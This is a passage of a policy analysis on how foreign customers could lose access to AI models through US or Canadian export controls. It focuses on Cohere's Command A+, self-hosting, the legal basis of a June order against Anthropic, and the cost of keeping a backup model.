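Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The first publicly confirmed access abroad came on 10 September, ninety days after the order, when the European Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA was probably gaining access for the first time, since it seems never to have had a working connection before the shutdown. No Korean or Australian organisation appears to have announced that it regained access, though security agencies and companies often keep such arrangements private.

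ENISA got access to Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and an unnamed insider said that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 either. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The announcement mentions no nationality requirement but names no foreign users.

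Waiting was therefore a much worse plan for a foreign security team than for a company that had lost Fable 5. A team that waited for Mythos 5, expecting it back within weeks, could have been without it until at least September. It would have done better to apply for OpenAI's security models in June and, if its rules allowed, to use GLM-5.2 for the simpler searches.

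## Whether access to Cohere could also be cut off

Moving to Cohere protected customers from another cutoff like June's only if they downloaded the model and ran it on machines they controlled. Customers who used Cohere's servers, or an American cloud company's, still depended on a company that could end the service within hours. American export rules appear not to cover Command A+ itself, because Cohere has published it, but they do cover the chips it runs on.

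### Who could stop each kind of service

Customers of Cohere's API and Model Vault depend on Cohere much as Fable 5's users depended on Anthropic. Cohere can withdraw a model or close an account, and a government with power over Cohere can order it to do so. Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by midnight on the day of the government order, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

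Customers can also use Command A+ through a cloud provider such as Microsoft. The Apache 2.0 licence lets any company host the model, so Cohere could not easily make the provider stop. But the provider could stop for its own reasons, and the US government could order an American provider to stop without involving Cohere or Canada. A European host reduces that risk. BetaKit reports that Cohere is deploying North on the "Sovereign Cloud" of the German software company SAP.

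Nobody can switch off a self-hosted copy from outside, but Cohere could stop new downloads by taking the files offline. A customer that plans to rely on self-hosting therefore has to download the model in advance.

| Arrangement | Who could stop it | How | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's API or Model Vault | Cohere, or a government with power over it | Withdrawing the model, closing an account or issuing an order | Hours |
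| A cloud provider's service | The provider, or a government with power over it | The same | Hours |
| The customer's own machines | The customer's own government | Banning the model | Probably weeks or longer |

### What American export law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs most US export controls. Its regulations reach well beyond American companies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* lists the main groups of items they cover:

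- anything in the United States
- anything of American origin, wherever it is
- foreign products in which controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the value, or more than 10% if they are going to certain embargoed countries
- some foreign products that companies make with specified American technology or equipment, even if the products contain nothing American

If a Canadian program worth $1 million contained $200,000 of controlled American software, or 20% of its value, the rules would cover its export from Canada to Iran but not to France. This rule probably matters little for Cohere's models, which Gomez says the company builds from scratch with "no external dependencies other than chips".

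Nvidia's advanced chips matter more. Factories outside the United States make them using American technology, so the last rule on the list covers them anywhere in the world. This gives Washington the authority to add a licence requirement, but not every sale needs a licence. Other rules decide which sales do, based on the destination, buyer and use.

A similar rule, from January 2025, covers certain AI model weights that foreign companies produce using advanced chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the regulation that created this rule. Mayer Brown says the current policy is not to enforce the rule, but its text was still in the regulations on 17 August 2026. Commerce might therefore be able to revive the rule without writing a new one.

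Command A+ appears to fall outside all of these rules because they exclude published software and technology. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, an item counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough, and Cohere did this with Command A+. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that even Anthropic might have used this exclusion as a defence, but Cohere's claim would be much stronger because Anthropic had never released Fable 5's weights.

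The exclusion does not protect everything Cohere sells. North is not published, a version of Command A+ that Cohere customised privately for one bank would not be, and Cohere's search models may not be either. A company could own a permanent copy of the model that writes its answers and still lose access to the software that finds the documents.

Commerce could also amend the exclusion so that it keeps control of powerful AI models even after they are posted online, as the same section already does for some computer files for making guns. Enforcing the change against existing copies would be very difficult. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods that inspectors can track by serial number. Unlike a GPU with a serial number, a 140 GB model file can be copied by anyone who has it.

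### What the June letter relied on

On 16 June, Bloomberg published Commerce's letter to Anthropic, which named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep items away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

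Both grounds depend on treating using a model as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this far from clear. Model weights are the easiest thing to control as technology, but Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers while foreign users sent questions and received answers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

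Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology gradually, because a rival can train its own model on enough of the model's answers. Harvard Law Review objects that people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with a lot of effort, from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Commerce would have an additional problem applying the same theory to Command A+, because the regulations don't cover published models. Letting a foreigner use one should therefore not count as a controlled export either. Commerce would probably need a new rule or a different power, such as economic sanctions.

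But a good legal defence does not keep a hosted service running, because this kind of letter takes effect at once. The head of the export control bureau told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed this one or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit eleven days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Cohere would probably also comply before challenging an order. The regulations also allow the bureau to notify individual companies that particular foreign-made items are under its control, and a company with American staff and customers would find such a notice hard to ignore.

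### What Canada could do

A German or Japanese customer that uses Cohere's API depends on Canada's government as well as on Cohere. Canada's Export and Import Permits Act lets the federal cabinet put goods and technology on a control list for security reasons without a vote in Parliament. Exporters then need a permit. In 2024 the cabinet added quantum computers and some advanced semiconductor technology.

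Canada could probably use this power to stop Cohere from sending unpublished weights abroad. It is less clear whether Canada could stop foreigners from using a model on a Canadian server, for the same reason the American order was doubtful. Canada's list generally exempts technology that is already public, so Command A+ should be exempt under the current rules.

Canada has strong reasons not to cut off foreign access to Cohere. Dina reports that the government agreed in October to invest up to $1.14 billion in the company, which plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030. Cutting off foreign customers would damage the government's investment and Cohere's main selling point. Pressure from Washington is the more plausible danger. Canada depends heavily on American trade and defence, so it might agree to match an American restriction.

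Using both Cohere's API and an American model is safer than using either alone, because one government's order is less likely to stop both. A customer that replaces Anthropic's servers with Cohere's still depends on a foreign government, although Canada's is probably less likely than the American one to cut it off.

### Cohere's American ties

Critics argue that Cohere is much less independent of the United States than its marketing suggests. Sobowale (2025), in *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?*, focuses on a C$725 million data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The Canadian government gave Cohere C$240 million towards it, from a programme meant to build up Canada's computing capacity. Cohere chose an American company, CoreWeave, as its partner. The head of Denvr Dataworks, a Canadian cloud company, called it "just ridiculous" that the money would go to a US company.

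Sobowale says Cohere chose CoreWeave because it was the faster option, with ready access to Nvidia's chips that the Canadian alternatives lacked. Frosst said he hoped Canadian companies would offer the same kind of infrastructure one day. Cohere has also named Bell as its preferred Canadian infrastructure provider.

The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD are both investors in Cohere, according to Baystreet's *Canada’s Cohere To Acquire German A.I. Company Aleph Alpha*. In October 2025 Hemmadi reported that a sizable share of Cohere's staff and business was in the United States. Sobowale criticises Cohere's work for customers of Palantir, an American data company with close links to US military and intelligence agencies.

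American courts have some power over Cohere too. Fourteen publishers, including the Toronto Star and Condé Nast, sued it in the US for training its models on their articles without permission. Cohere called the case "misguided and frivolous", but in November 2025 a judge refused to dismiss it. If the publishers won, a court could conceivably restrict how Cohere offers the affected models.

Gomez and Frosst don't deny that Cohere depends on other countries, but they reject the idea that independence requires making everything at home. Gomez told Nolan that countries cannot each have every layer of AI technology, from data centres to models, and "need to find multiple partners for those layers". Frosst compares AI to electricity. Ontario gets about 55% of its power from nuclear plants, which need foreign parts and expertise, but people in Ontario decide whether the plants run. *Cohere co-founder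 Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026) reports a June talk in which he said the danger lies in relying entirely on a few outside providers.

This is a reasonable standard, and a self-hosted copy of Command A+ largely meets it. A server, like a power plant, keeps running for a while after a foreign supplier stops sending parts. CoreWeave and Cohere's American investors cannot stop a model running on a customer's own machines.

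Cohere itself does less well by the same standard. Its published hardware requirements for Command A+ list only Nvidia chips, and AMD would help little as a second partner in a dispute with Washington, because it is also American. Gomez told Nolan that domestically controlled infrastructure is "the first piece of the puzzle", yet Cohere chose a foreign company for its subsidised data centre. The critics are therefore right that the United States could make it much harder for Cohere to train new models and run hosted services, but their argument applies much less to a model that a customer has already downloaded.

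### The Aleph Alpha deal

Cohere announced in April 2026 that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls the deal an acquisition in substance, because Cohere's shareholders were to get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Schwarz Group, the German retail company that had backed Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million to Cohere's next funding round.

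*Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the companies signed a business combination agreement only in September. They planned to have more than 1,000 staff, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. Regulators still had to approve the deal, which the companies expected to complete by the end of the year. Neither company appears to have announced its completion by early December.

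The deal was still a plan in June, so European buyers could get little from it then. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* says the combined company would offer its models on STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud service. This was the deal's most useful promise, because a German ministry without its own GPUs could then use Cohere's models without depending on an American cloud provider. The supplier would also have German staff and existing public-sector customers.

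Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha was unlikely to produce a much stronger model quickly. Aleph Alpha said it developed specialised language models for Europe, but The Decoder reported that it had already stopped competing to build large ones. The deal also would not help buyers whose rules required European ownership, because Cohere said in April that it would remain Canadian-owned (Hemmadi, 2026).

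### What a downloaded copy does not secure

The licence for Command A+ does not cover Cohere's next model, which the company could sell only as a hosted service or release under the non-commercial terms it used before. The customer would then have to find another developer or keep using a model from May 2026 while its competitors moved to better ones.

Customers could also lose Cohere's support. Cohere's engineers work alongside Bell's, and a customer that relied on similar help would have to replace it if Cohere withdrew, failed or changed owners. Someone also has to fix security flaws in the software that runs the model. A bank with its own AI engineers could manage this, but a small public agency might have nobody who could repair a model it was legally free to run.

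Broken chips are a more predictable problem. Command A+ needs at least two H100s. If each has a 5% chance of failing in a year (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With a spare third chip, the model stops only if at least two of the three fail, which has about a 0.7% chance of happening. A cautious customer should therefore buy the spare in advance.

Buying chips during a dispute could be much harder. American rules already cover the chips wherever they are, and count a change of user within the same foreign country as a transfer. If Commerce required a licence for transfers, a customer might need permission even to buy a second-hand GPU from another company in its own country. Existing chips would keep working, so the customer would probably have years before a shortage shut its system down completely, but it could not easily expand the system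 or run a larger model.

### How much control is worth when the model is weaker

Suppose a company loses $10,000 each day it has no usable model and expects one nineteen-day shutdown every year. If Command A+ could do all of the work, using it all year would avoid a loss of $190,000. But the company would be using a weaker model on the other 346 days. Spread over those days, $190,000 is $549 a day, or about eleven hours of an employee's time at $50 an hour. If the weaker model added more checking and correction than that each day, switching permanently would cost more than the shutdown.

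If the company expected a shutdown only once every five years, the limit would fall to about $105 a day, or two hours of work. A large team could easily spend that long correcting extra mistakes.

Keeping Command A+ only as a backup makes more sense for most companies. Two H100s on standby cost about $43,000 a year at spot prices, so on these figures they would pay for themselves if shutdowns came at least about once every four years. If Command A+ could do only half of the work, shutdowns would have to come about once every two years. A company could spend far less by downloading the model, testing it on rented chips and renting them again in an emergency, but other companies might be trying to rent the same chips at that point.

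These sums also hold only if the company has no other model. Most of Fable 5's customers still had Opus 4.8, so they would have needed Command A+ only if the American restrictions had spread.

Some evidence suggests that the restrictions could spread to other developers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that letters like the one to Anthropic often come before broader public restrictions. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It adds that Commerce could set technical thresholds for all developers. But Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities.

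Even a general threshold might not create much need for Command A+. It would presumably target the most capable models, so American models at Command A+'s level, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, would probably stay on sale. Cohere's protection is most valuable in a political dispute where Washington cuts off a whole country or organisation, whatever model it uses. Frosst had this in mind in 2025 when he said America was willing to "turn off access to tech, based on political reasons".

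Control should therefore matter most to foreign governments, armed forces and essential services, which are more likely to face such a dispute and would suffer more from an interruption. For example, a foreign ministry searching its own archives could reasonably accept somewhat worse answers from a system that no other government can switch off.
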